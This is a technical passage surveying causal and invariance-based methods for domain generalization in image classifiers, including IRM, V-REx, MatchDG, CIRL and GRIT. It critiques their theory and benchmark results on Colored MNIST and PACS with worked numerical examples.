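The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and a random 25% of labels are then flipped. Each digit is coloured red or green with a probability that depends on the final label. Shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour predicts it 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

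The penalty is positive for colour and zero for shape in a simple example where the labels are coded as +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error. A colour-based predictor outputs $c$ for one colour and $-c$ for the other. Its gradient in each domain is $c^2 - \rho c$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between colour and label. Since $\rho$ is 0.8 in one training domain and 0.6 in the other, the best $c$ is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The compromise $c = 0.7$ gives gradients of −0.07 and +0.07, whose squares add up to a penalty of 0.0098. For shape, $\rho$ is 0.5 in both domains, so $c = 0.5$ is best in both and the penalty is zero. The losses add up to 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for shape, so colour gives the lower objective under ERM, and shape gives the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.5.

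Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method and reported these average accuracies:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network relied mainly on colour. IRM came within about 6 points of a network that could not see colour at all.

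However, the researchers chose the settings in a way that favours IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRM network was selected for the highest minimum accuracy over the training *and test* domains, whereas the ERM settings were arbitrary. IRM was also among the methods that scored about 10% in Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's comparison, which did no tuning on test data. The 66.9% is therefore evidence that some setting of the penalty leads to the shape solution, but a user without labelled test images would still have to find that setting.

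Colored MNIST also cannot test whether IRM is better than a simpler penalty that matches features within each class across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this penalty could in principle solve the task equally well, because the digit shapes and the proportions of the two labels are the same in every domain. IRM should have the advantage when the mix of digits changes between domains.

### How many domains it takes

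Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear predictor that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains, provided that the training domains differ enough from each other and there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them. Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent combinations of those dimensions that it keeps. With 100 dimensions and rank 50, the result requires more than 52 domains. They tried to extend it to non-linear models and could not.

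Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training domains IRM needs in a simple model of classification. Each image mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose average value for each class depends on the domain. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the training data are unlimited. If the mixing is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training domains (barring coincidences in how the domains are arranged). With $d_e$ domains or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM does not select the invariant one.

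With too few training domains, the invariance constraint can allow a classifier that relies on environmental features. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and the greenness and brightness of the background each have noise of variance 1. In the first training domain, greenness and brightness average 2 and 1 for the positive class, and −2 and −1 for the negative class. In the second, the two features swap values. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for the positive class and −3 for the negative class in both domains. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, and the constraint allows it. In a new domain where both features average −1 for the positive class, this classifier usually predicts the wrong class. A third training domain where both average 1 for the positive class would rule it out, because no weighted sum of greenness and brightness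 has the same best classifier in all three training domains.

Each new domain removes one such combination. PACS has four domains, so holding one out leaves three for training. Photographs, paintings and cartoons surely differ in more than two independent ways, so the linear theorem gives little reason to expect IRM to work on PACS.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the mixing is non-linear, a predictor can score almost perfectly on the IRM objective and still fail. They construct one that uses only invariant features in a region around the training data and behaves like the ERM predictor everywhere else. The fraction of training images outside that region shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features, $d_e$. When $d_e$ is 100, the bound on this fraction can be about 4 in a million, so the difference does not show in the loss or the penalty. In a test domain far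 enough from all the training domains, the predictor matches ERM on nearly every image. If the correlations are also reversed strongly enough there, it misclassifies nearly all of them.

The theorem proves that the objective cannot rule out such predictors, but not that training a network by gradient descent would find one, since networks may favour simpler functions. It still removes IRM's guarantee in domains unlike those seen in training, where IRM was supposed to be most useful. If the training domains cover the range of possible shifts, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do just as well.

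### The gap between the ideal and the practical penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which more training domains need not fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, and made shape the stronger cue. Shape is right 90% of the time everywhere. Colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% at test. They calculated the loss (half the squared error) of the best predictor under each objective:

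| Predictor | Colour right 80% | Colour right 75% | Colour right 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ideal IRM uses only shape and has the same loss in every domain. The practical version depends on colour more than ERM does, and increasing the penalty strengthens that dependence.

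This happens because the ideal constraint requires the prediction to be right on average for each value of the features, whereas the gradient penalty tests only one average per domain, $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\Phi]$, in which errors can cancel. When shape and colour agree, the IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.956, although the true average label is 0.946 in the first domain and 0.929 in the second. When they conflict, it outputs 0.294 in favour of shape, although the true averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The first prediction is overconfident and the second is underconfident, and the two errors cancel in both domains. They also cancel at any other reliability of colour, which is why adding domains where colour is right more than 72% of the time changes nothing.

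The failure here affects the confidence of the predictions, not their accuracy. All three trained predictors follow shape when shape and colour conflict, so they are 90% accurate in every domain. The failure was also milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the same proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when they fed shape and colour to the network separately, which is closer to the two-input model.

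Even exact invariance is fragile in finite samples. In a version with three training domains, the exact form of the practical condition allowed a useful predictor. When Kamath and colleagues moved the proportions by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error, the condition instead led to the predictor that always outputs 0. $\lambda$ must therefore be large enough to discourage the use of colour and small enough to tolerate noise, and we cannot determine that range from the training domains alone.

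### Repairs

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replaced the gradient penalty with a simpler one. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the losses across the $m$ training domains:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

In the calculation for Colored MNIST, the colour predictor has losses of 0.185 and 0.325 in the two domains, while the shape predictor has a loss of 0.375 in both. A large $\beta$ favours the shape predictor because its losses are equal, even though they are higher. V-REx scored 68.7% on the test domain with the settings used for IRM, which had been tuned on that domain.

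Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear structural causal model, equal losses across training domains identify the direct causes of the label if the data include all those causes and three different interventions on every input variable. The label must also be equally noisy for all inputs. If one domain is harder than the others for reasons no classifier can fix, such as blurred images, V-REx can equalise the losses only by making predictions worse elsewhere. IRM does better in that case, but V-REx does better when the mix of digits or colours also differs between training domains. When these differences were most extreme, none of 340 random settings lifted IRM above chance, and only 2% to 24% of them did so for V-REx.

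*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) finds a related weakness in safety training when one context has reliable supervision and another has noisy supervision. A V-REx-style penalty shrinks whenever the gap between the two losses shrinks, so training can improve the objective by making the model worse in the reliable context. The paper proposes treating the reliable loss as a fixed reference, so that the penalty acts only on the noisy loss. In Colored MNIST, however, a model that stops using colour will have a higher loss in the easier domain. Whether V-REx should be allowed to raise a loss therefore depends on why the domains differ.

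Photographs labelled by people pose a more basic problem for IRM. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) ask whether the invariant features contain everything the image reveals about the label. They probably do in most photo collections, since annotators look at the cow and the grass adds no information about the label. Colored MNIST is different because colour is based on the labels after some have been randomly flipped, so it carries information about the label that shape lacks. IRM beat ERM by about 50 points on the original Colored MNIST but had no advantage on a version where colour added no information beyond shape.

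In the second situation, many classifiers make no errors in any training domain. One might use shape alone, and another might add a little weight on the background, too little to change any training decision. Both satisfy the invariance constraint when the loss simply counts errors. They come apart only when a background more extreme than any in training outweighs the shape. More domains of the same kind do not help. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an information bottleneck, which prefers the representation that keeps the least information while still predicting well. In practice, this is a penalty on the variance of the output:

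$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big]$$

The bottleneck can also be used without the invariance penalty, and the results suggest that it accounts for most of the improvement on such data. On a synthetic task of this kind with three training domains, the error was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM and 0% for the bottleneck with or without the penalty. With six domains, the error was 2% for the bottleneck alone and 43% for the bottleneck with the penalty. The penalty helped on tasks where the spurious feature carried extra information, as in the original Colored MNIST. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success in linear classification if a gap separates the classes in the training data and the invariant features in new domains may fall outside the range seen in training.

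IRM keeps the average label for given features constant across domains. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) instead keeps the average features for a given label constant, much like matching within classes. On one version of Colored MNIST, this method reduced the test loss to between 0.64 and 0.66, compared with 0.58 for a predictor trained without the spurious correlation. IRMv1 remained at 0.69, the loss of a classifier that gives both labels a probability of one half.

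*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of why these penalties behave so differently. It examines how much weight a model gives to a shortcut, meaning a feature that works only under the training conditions, as the penalty gets stronger. A small weight $b$ on the shortcut lowers the training loss in proportion to $b$, but near zero the V-REx penalty grows only with $b^2$. For small enough $b$ the benefit is larger than the penalty, so V-REx shrinks the weight without bringing it to zero. Under IRM, the weight can rise and fall as the penalty gets stronger, then drop sharply. Matching the average features across domains can remove the shortcut at a finite penalty strength.

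Wang and colleagues confirmed these patterns in small networks, including some trained on a task built from MNIST. They defined the features in advance, so the experiments do not test whether a large network finds the right features in photographs. Even in this simple setting, the penalties began to damage stable features earlier with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data pooled from several sources, also warns that IRM's advantage over ERM depends on sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

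### What causal reading the solution allows

IRM learns from images, labels and a record of which domain each image came from, without an explicit causal graph. Arjovsky and colleagues regard this as a strength, because nobody knows how to draw a graph over hundreds of thousands of pixels. They use causal theory to explain why the method should work. A predictor is invariant across all possible domains exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes, provided those domains include every intervention that leaves the label's average given those causes unchanged and keeps the label's noise within limits.

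*Against All Likelihood* (2026) goes further and presents the invariant predictor as the causal one, using the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$. This is correct in the example because $X_1$ causes $Y$ in the equations and the domains may change $X_2$ in any way. Real training domains cover far fewer interventions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats invariance as a natural goal when the domains are interventions that change nuisance correlations and preserve a causal rule. Whether the domains meet this condition depends on how the data were collected.

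An effect of the label is as invariant as a cause if no domain changes how the effect arises. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer symptom that may be the same in populations with different skin tones. IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest loss, so it would use such a symptom along with the causes if the symptom improved the predictions.

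Invariance also does not show whether the label causes the invariant features or the features cause the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that their model fits the data equally well either way. Similarly, one could generate Colored MNIST by picking a digit and flipping its label a quarter of the time, or by picking a label and drawing a digit that matches it three quarters of the time. Both procedures produce the same images and labels, so IRM learns the same thing from them.

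The solution also does not show which features the network uses. In the ideal version of IRM, any reversible scrambling of the representation works equally well if the classifier undoes it, so a single coordinate need not correspond to shape or to anything else a person would recognise. In IRMv1, the representation is just the prediction. An observer can test whether the network ignores colour by recolouring the digits and checking whether its predictions change, but the training objective does not provide this information.

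A successful IRM solution therefore supports only the conclusion that the learned features have nearly the same relation to the label in the training domains. Extending this to new domains requires assumptions about what can change there. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the penalties in general, noting that correlations in a finite number of training domains do not uniquely determine which features are sensitive to the domain. Identifying those features requires further structural assumptions or causal knowledge.

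## Simulated interventions, matching and independence penalties

Correlations in a few training domains are not enough to tell which features will stay reliable in new domains. Some causal methods therefore add pairs of images that have the same content but differ in style. Two photographs of the same cow, one on grass and one on sand, would show which pixel changes don't affect the label. Most datasets contain no such pairs, so researchers search the training domains for images that resemble each other, or edit an image and treat the edit as an intervention.

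### Matching images of the same object

MatchDG, developed by Mahajan and colleagues, searches for matching images. It builds on their latent-object graph, in which an object $O$ determines the causal features $X_C$. An object here is a set of images with the same causal features, such as photographs of one person from several angles.

The graph implies $X_C \perp D \mid O$: for a given object, the causal features do not depend on the domain $D$. The same need not hold for a whole class, which is why class-by-class matching failed in the two-number example. If the sketches show mostly galloping horses and the photographs mostly grazing ones, a penalty on whole classes counts against a feature that describes the horse's outline correctly. The objective therefore compares only images of the same object:

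$$\min_{h,\Phi} \; \sum_d L_d\big(h(\Phi(X)), Y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\Omega(j,k)=1} \mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j), \Phi(x_k)\big)$$

$L_d$ is the classification loss in domain $d$, $h$ is the classifier, and $\Omega(j,k)=1$ when images $j$ and $k$ show the same object in different domains. A feature extractor with a constant output would make the second term zero, so the first term is needed to preserve class information.

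Matching within classes can fail even when the causal features have the same distribution in every domain. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two features. One had a simple linear relation to the label, which noise disturbed in 0% of cases in one training domain, 10% in the other and 100% in the test domain. The other feature had a more complicated but stable relation. Methods that match distributions within classes scored between 55.9% and 64.7% in the test domain, against 57.6% for ERM. Matching points with the same value of the stable feature gave 77.8%. The researchers conjecture that networks learn the simple feature first and keep it because it can also satisfy the class-by-class penalty.

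That experiment used knowledge of the stable feature. For data where nobody has recorded the objects, MatchDG infers the matches in two phases. It begins by pairing each image with a random image of the same class from another domain. It then trains the feature extractor with a contrastive loss, which for a pair $(j,k)$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,k)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,k)/\tau} + \sum_{i:\, y_i \neq y_j} e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,i)/\tau}}$$

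where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the features and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as the paired images become more similar to each other and less similar to images of other classes. Every few passes through the data, the method pairs each image again, this time with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain. In the second phase it computes the matches once more and trains a classifier with the matching penalty.

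The procedure assumes that images of the same class have more similar causal features than images of different classes. This assumption does not determine which of several horse images is the right match for a given horse image. The procedure selects the match using the features it has learned so far, which may reflect posture or background.

Rotated MNIST gives a way to check, because each domain contains the same handwritten digits at a different angle and the true matches are known. These are the accuracies at 0° and 90°, which were not among the training angles:

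| Training angles | ERM | Random matches within a class | MatchDG | True matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |

About 29% of MatchDG's matches were correct, compared with 16% of those based on ERM features. On a similar dataset of clothing images, the figures were 18% and 2%. Better matches clearly help, and with two training angles MatchDG achieved about half of the possible gain over ERM.

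PACS has no true matches, since its sketches and photographs do not depict the same individual animals. With ResNet-18, MatchDG averaged 83.21% on PACS, compared with 81.70% for ERM and 81.87% for random matches. A hybrid version that also pairs each image with an edited copy of itself reached 84.35%. Results were similar on chest X-rays from three sources, where the researchers had shifted the healthy training images downwards to create a spurious cue. MatchDG alone beat ERM on one source (58.2% against 55.1%) and fell slightly below it on the other two. The hybrid scored 9.2 and 4.2 points above ERM on two sources and 0.3 points below it on the third. Pairs known to share content helped more than pairs inferred by the network.

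### When an edit counts as an intervention

An edited copy has the same content as the original only if the edit leaves the content alone. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, turn this into a formal condition. In their graph, a hidden confounder, such as the country where someone took the photograph, affects both the domain and the class. The domain causes some features of the image, $h_d$, and the class causes others, $h_y$. The image is $x = f(h_d, h_y)$. A real intervention on $h_d$ might mean carrying sand to a pasture before photographing the cow. Editing the photograph can replace this work if

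$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d, h_y)\big) = f\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d), h_y\big)$$

The left side represents taking a photograph and then editing it, and the right side represents changing the scene and then taking the photograph. The condition requires both to give the same image. A random change of hue meets this condition if hue belongs entirely to $h_d$, but violates it if the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

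Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that users usually cannot validate the condition in real applications. An edit may miss some of the domain's features or damage some of the class's. It can still improve accuracy if it weakens the spurious link more than it harms the useful signal. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for estimating causal effects. It treats augmentation as a soft intervention (one that changes how a variable arises without fixing its value) and shows that this reduces confounding bias exactly when it changes the input along spurious features. So the user must already know something about which features are spurious.

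Ilse and colleagues offer a partial substitute for that knowledge. They train a classifier to predict the domain under each of ten common edits, such as rotation or a change of brightness, and select the edits that make the domain hardest to predict. This measures how much information about the domain an edit destroys, but not how much information about the class is lost with it.

The edit behind several causal methods for images comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Amplitude mixing keeps the phases of an image $x$ and blends its amplitudes with those of another training image $x'$:

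$$\hat{\mathcal A}(x) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal A(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal A(x')$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. The inverse transform then combines the new amplitudes with the old phases to give the edited image.

A two-pixel example shows the effect. The transform of a two-pixel image consists of the sum of its brightness values and their difference. These are 4 and 2 for the image (3, 1), and 10 and −6 for (2, 8). The amplitudes are the absolute values of these numbers, and the phases are their signs. Averaging the two images' amplitudes gives 7 and 4, which with the signs of the first image transform back to (5.5, 1.5). The brightness and contrast differ from those of the first image, but the left pixel is still brighter.

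In full-sized images, phase preserves most outlines. Xu and colleagues found that images rebuilt from phase alone closely resemble the output of edge detectors. They trained networks on such images from one PACS domain at a time and tested them on all four. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training images in 11 of the 16 combinations. However, it was 11.5 points lower when networks trained on cartoons were tested on photographs, and 5.4 points lower when those trained on paintings were. The researchers suggest that good performance on photographs may also require amplitude.

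Amplitude therefore carries more than style. It contains much of an image's texture, which Ilse and colleagues list with shape among the features that the class causes. Mixing the amplitudes of a giraffe and a house may blur the giraffe's patches, which help to identify it. The best maximum for $\lambda$ was 1.0 on PACS but 0.2 on Office-Home, so the right amount of mixing also depends on the dataset.

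Xu and colleagues' method, FACT, uses amplitude mixing without a structural causal model. It also trains the network to give matching predictions for the original and edited images. The targets come from a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the trained network's.

### From amplitude mixing to CIRL

Lv and colleagues use the same edit in Causality Inspired Representation Learning (CIRL), but interpret it as an intervention on the non-causal factors $U$. They think the causal factors $S$ should be separate from $U$, independent of one another, and sufficient to predict the class, so they look for features with these properties as a proxy for $S$.

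The first two properties share one loss. The network computes $N$ features for each image in a batch and for its edited copy, and the method standardises each feature across the batch. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between feature $i$ of the originals and feature $j$ of the copies. The loss is half the squared distance between this cross-correlation matrix and the identity matrix $I$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Fac}} = \tfrac12 \lVert C - I \rVert_F^2 = \tfrac12 \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij}^2$$

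The first sum is small when each feature keeps its value relative to the rest of the batch after the edit. The second is small when different features are weakly correlated.

A year earlier, Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, had introduced nearly the same loss for learning from unlabelled images:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij}^2$$

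With $\lambda = 1$, the Barlow Twins loss is exactly twice the CIRL loss. It is based on Horace Barlow's proposal in neuroscience that sensory processing recodes redundant inputs into independent components, and is derived without reference to causes. Zbontar and colleagues compared two versions of each image, randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred. Both terms of the loss proved necessary. A simple classifier on the resulting features scored 71.4% on ImageNet, a large photo collection, but 57.3% without the second term and 0.1% without the first.

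The two methods weight the diagonal and off-diagonal terms differently. Zbontar and colleagues used 8,192 outputs and $\lambda = 0.005$, so the off-diagonal terms together have about 41 times the weight of the diagonal terms. In CIRL with ResNet-18, which has 512 features, the ratio is 511. CIRL also trains on class labels, and its copies differ mainly in amplitude.

For the third property, CIRL adds an adversarial mask. A small network, the masker, selects the most useful features for each image (60% of them on PACS). One classifier predicts the class from these, and a second classifier predicts it from the rest. With $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{sup}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{inf}}$ as the losses of the two classifiers, training alternates between two goals:

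$$\min_{\text{features, classifiers}} \mathcal L_{\mathrm{sup}} + \mathcal L_{\mathrm{inf}} + \tau \mathcal L_{\mathrm{Fac}}, \qquad \min_{\text{masker}} \mathcal L_{\mathrm{sup}} - \mathcal L_{\mathrm{inf}}$$

The masker finds the features that contribute least, and the feature extractor is then trained to make them informative. Because $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Fac}}$ discourages copies of existing features, Lv and colleagues expect these weak features to capture new information. After training, the first classifier uses all the features.

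### Does the causal reading hold?

Lv and colleagues motivate CIRL with a dataset in which all the giraffes stand on grass, so a network may learn to recognise the grass instead. Yet their equations make content $S$ and style $U$ independent. If grass belongs to $U$, then giraffes are no more likely than guitars to appear on grass, and the background doesn't help a network that already recognises the animal. The equations can describe a different failure, in which a new domain contains styles that were missing from training. To describe the giraffe problem, the graph must allow content and style to be correlated, as Ilse and colleagues do with a hidden confounder.

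The algorithm itself does not need this independence. It only requires features to stay stable when the amplitude changes, and a good giraffe detector can meet this requirement even if every giraffe stands on grass. But amplitude mixing changes the image's colours and contrast while the phases preserve the outlines of both the giraffe and the savannah, so a network could still use the savannah to predict the class.

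The mask does not exclude this shortcut either, because it favours any feature that helps predict the label in the training domains, and grass helps if all the giraffes stand on it. Lv and colleagues call the resulting features "causally sufficient", but the mask only measures how well they predict the label.

Requiring features to be independent has a similar problem. Lv and colleagues derive this requirement from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, but that principle does not imply that the variables themselves are independent. For example, a giraffe's long neck and long legs both help to identify it, and they nearly always occur together.

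The loss also does not measure independence. Suppose one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and a second feature is its square. Their correlation is zero, although the first completely determines the second. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) studies such redundancies beyond pairwise correlation in representations trained with Barlow Twins.

Even perfect decorrelation would not assign one causal factor to each feature. Suppose the features $z$ are the same before and after the edit and have the identity as their correlation matrix, so that the loss is zero. Multiply them by any rotation matrix $Q$. The new features $Qz$ have the matrix $Q I Q^\top = I$, and the loss is still zero. If one feature described the neck and another the legs, a rotation could turn them into two mixtures of neck and legs, with no change in the loss. (In training, the loss does not reach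 zero anyway. A batch of $B$ images gives $C$ a rank of at most $B-1$, so 512 features would need more than 512 images, and Lv and colleagues used batches of 16. Over many batches, the loss can still push the correlations down.)

A supplementary experiment on CIRL helps assess whether amplitude mixing imitates a change of domain. Average accuracy on PACS was 86.17% when images were mixed only with others from the same domain, 86.01% when they were mixed only with images from different domains, and 86.32% when they were mixed with images from any domain. Mixing across domains was no better than mixing within them, so the benefit may come from varied amplitudes in general. CIRL's attention maps provide separate evidence about which parts of an image the network uses.

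### What the accuracy figures can attribute

Lv and colleagues removed parts of CIRL and measured the average accuracy on PACS with ResNet-18, leaving out one domain at a time:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 79.94% |
| Factorisation alone | 83.05% |
| Intervention alone | 84.99% |
| Factorisation and mask | 84.64% |
| Intervention and factorisation | 85.43% |
| Full CIRL | 86.32% |
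| FACT, as Lv and colleagues quote it | 85.69% |

CIRL improves on pooled training by 6.38 points. Its intervention module alone provides 5.05 of these, and the other two modules add the remaining 1.33. FACT, which uses the same augmentation without the causal model, comes within 0.63 points of CIRL. By these figures, most of the improvement does not require the causal model.

The comparison with FACT may understate CIRL's advantage. Xu and colleagues obtained FACT's 85.69% by choosing the best network on the test domain, to match a method they were comparing it with. When they chose the network on held-out data from the training domains, FACT averaged 84.51%. Lv and colleagues say they set CIRL's parameters with validation data from the training domains. If they also chose their final networks that way, the fair difference is 1.81 points. The same table lists MatchDG at 84.56%, its result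 with test-domain selection, instead of 83.21%.

Results from different laboratories vary by about as much as these gaps. Mahajan and colleagues measured 81.70% for ERM on PACS with the same type of network, 1.76 points above the baseline in the table. Xu and colleagues reached 83.44% with amplitude mixing alone and 83.71% when they also required consistent predictions. Both scores are more than a point below that of CIRL's intervention module, which does much the same thing. A difference of one or two points between papers could therefore come from the training procedure.

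Consistency helps even without amplitude mixing. When Xu and colleagues removed the mixing from FACT, the two copies of each image differed only in ordinary random crops, flips and colour changes, and accuracy was still 82.71%. CIRL reached 83.05% with its factorisation loss but without its intervention module. Neither result depends on an edit that singles out non-causal factors.

The ablation is fair evidence that each module helps on PACS. CIRL also beat FACT on digits (82.5% against 81.5%) and Office-Home (67.12% against 66.56%). But no row of the table isolates the effect of causal modelling, because each module can also be described without causes, as data augmentation, redundancy reduction, or training that makes weak features useful. The combination came from the SCM, but someone could have arrived at the same program without it. A causal model would add more if it predicted which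 edits help on which dataset, as the graphs of Kaur and colleagues did for independence penalties.

### What paired images can guarantee

Good pairs do come with a guarantee, and it covers the giraffe problem. By the theorem of *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching*, a classifier with the lowest training loss that ignores style is also optimal in new domains without new content. The proof is short. Write $x^c$ for the causal factors. If the classifier ignores the other factors, its prediction is some function $Q(y \mid x^c)$, and its loss in the training domain $s$ is

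$$-\,\mathbb E_{x^c \sim P^s}\, \mathbb E_{y \sim P^*(y \mid x^c)} \big[\log Q(y \mid x^c)\big]$$

Minimising this objective makes the inner average as good as possible for every $x^c$ that occurs in training. A new domain changes how often each $x^c$ occurs, but not the inner average. The formula no longer depends on the distribution of styles, so content and style may be correlated in any way.

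*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) states a condition for generalising without invariance. If the training data cover every combination of causal and spurious factors, the best predictor on those data is the best in every domain. This would require images of giraffes on grass, sand, snow and every other background. With invariance, the training data only have to cover the content, but the classifier has to learn from the pairs which changes to ignore. The proof assumes that it has learned this completely.

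Edits often preserve the content of one class and destroy that of another. If someone cuts a giraffe out of a photograph and pastes it onto an empty landscape, a zebra in the original background disappears. The pair shares its giraffe features but not its zebra features, and a penalty on all features would suppress the zebra detector. Logit attribution matching therefore compares only what each feature contributes to the score of the labelled class $y$:

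$$\sum_u \big[ \big(f_u(x) - f_u(\tilde x)\big)\, w_{uy} \big]^2$$

Here $f_u$ is feature $u$, $\tilde x$ is the edited image, and $w_{uy}$ is the weight that connects the feature to the class.

The experiments separate the effect of adding edited images from the effect of the penalty. Across five benchmarks, ERM averaged 71.4%. Adding edits designed for each dataset raised the average to 78.7%, and adding the logit attribution matching penalty raised it to 81.1%, so three quarters of the gain came from the extra images. Full feature matching, the kind of penalty that MatchDG uses, averaged 79.0%. On PACS it scored 81.7%, well below both the edited images without a penalty (84.5%) and logit attribution matching (86.0%). The edits for PACS also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn photographs into art, cartoons and sketches. These are the styles of the test domains, so part of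 the gain may come from imitating them.

Real pairs are limited in number and imperfect. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, ask how far such pairs can be trusted. Their method works on the features of a pretrained network that no longer changes. For each pair it computes the difference $\delta_j$ between the two feature vectors, and it then forms the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j \delta_j^\top$$

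from all $k$ pairs. The directions in which the pairs differ most are its estimate of the unstable directions. GRIT removes these from the features before it fits a classifier.

An ordinary consistency penalty on a linear classifier with weights $w$ equals $\lambda\, w^\top \Sigma\, w$. Suppose the squared differences within pairs average 4 along an unstable feature and, because the pairs are imperfect, 1 along a stable one. The penalty is then $\lambda(4w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which discourages the classifier from using either feature. If GRIT removes the right number of directions, it removes the unstable one completely and leaves the stable one unchanged.

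Its guarantee rests on this bound for a new domain $q$:

$$R_q(w) \le R_p(w) + C(w) + \rho\, \lVert P_U w \rVert$$

$R_p$ is the training loss, $C$ is the change in loss from a different mix of stable features, $\rho$ measures the size of the unstable shift, and $\lVert P_U w \rVert$ measures how much the classifier relies on unstable directions. Pairs help reduce $\lVert P_U w \rVert$. With enough pairs, the error in estimating the unstable directions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ and grows with the noise in the pairs relative to the weakest unstable variation they show. The theorem also assumes that some linear projection of the features has the same relation to the label in every domain.

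Bai and colleagues combined GRIT with eight training objectives, and it improved the average accuracy of all eight on versions of both Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. It beat a consistency penalty that used the same pairs in 15 of 16 comparisons. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues, pairs that varied only one cue worked less well on the hardest group of images than a mix of pairs that varied the background and pairs that varied the object. Amplitude mixing has the same limitation, because producing more edited copies never yields one that shows a giraffe without its savannah.

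## Whether shape, colour and texture play the roles assigned to them

Paired images and penalties leave open which attributes of an image count as content. Some recent causal methods settle the matter in advance for every dataset: shape determines the class and is stable, while colour and texture vary with the domain. With $S$ for shape, $C$ for colour, $T$ for texture and $d$ for the domain, the assumption is

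$$Y := h(S, N_Y), \qquad P^{d}(Y \mid S)\ \text{is the same for every}\ d, \qquad P^{d}(Y \mid C, T)\ \text{may change with}\ d$$

Three questions about an attribute such as shape, colour or texture are easily confused: whether it defines the class, whether a model relies on it, and whether it stays stable across domains. The first depends on the meaning of the label. An experimenter can answer the second for a trained network by changing the attribute and checking the output. Answering the third requires data from several domains.

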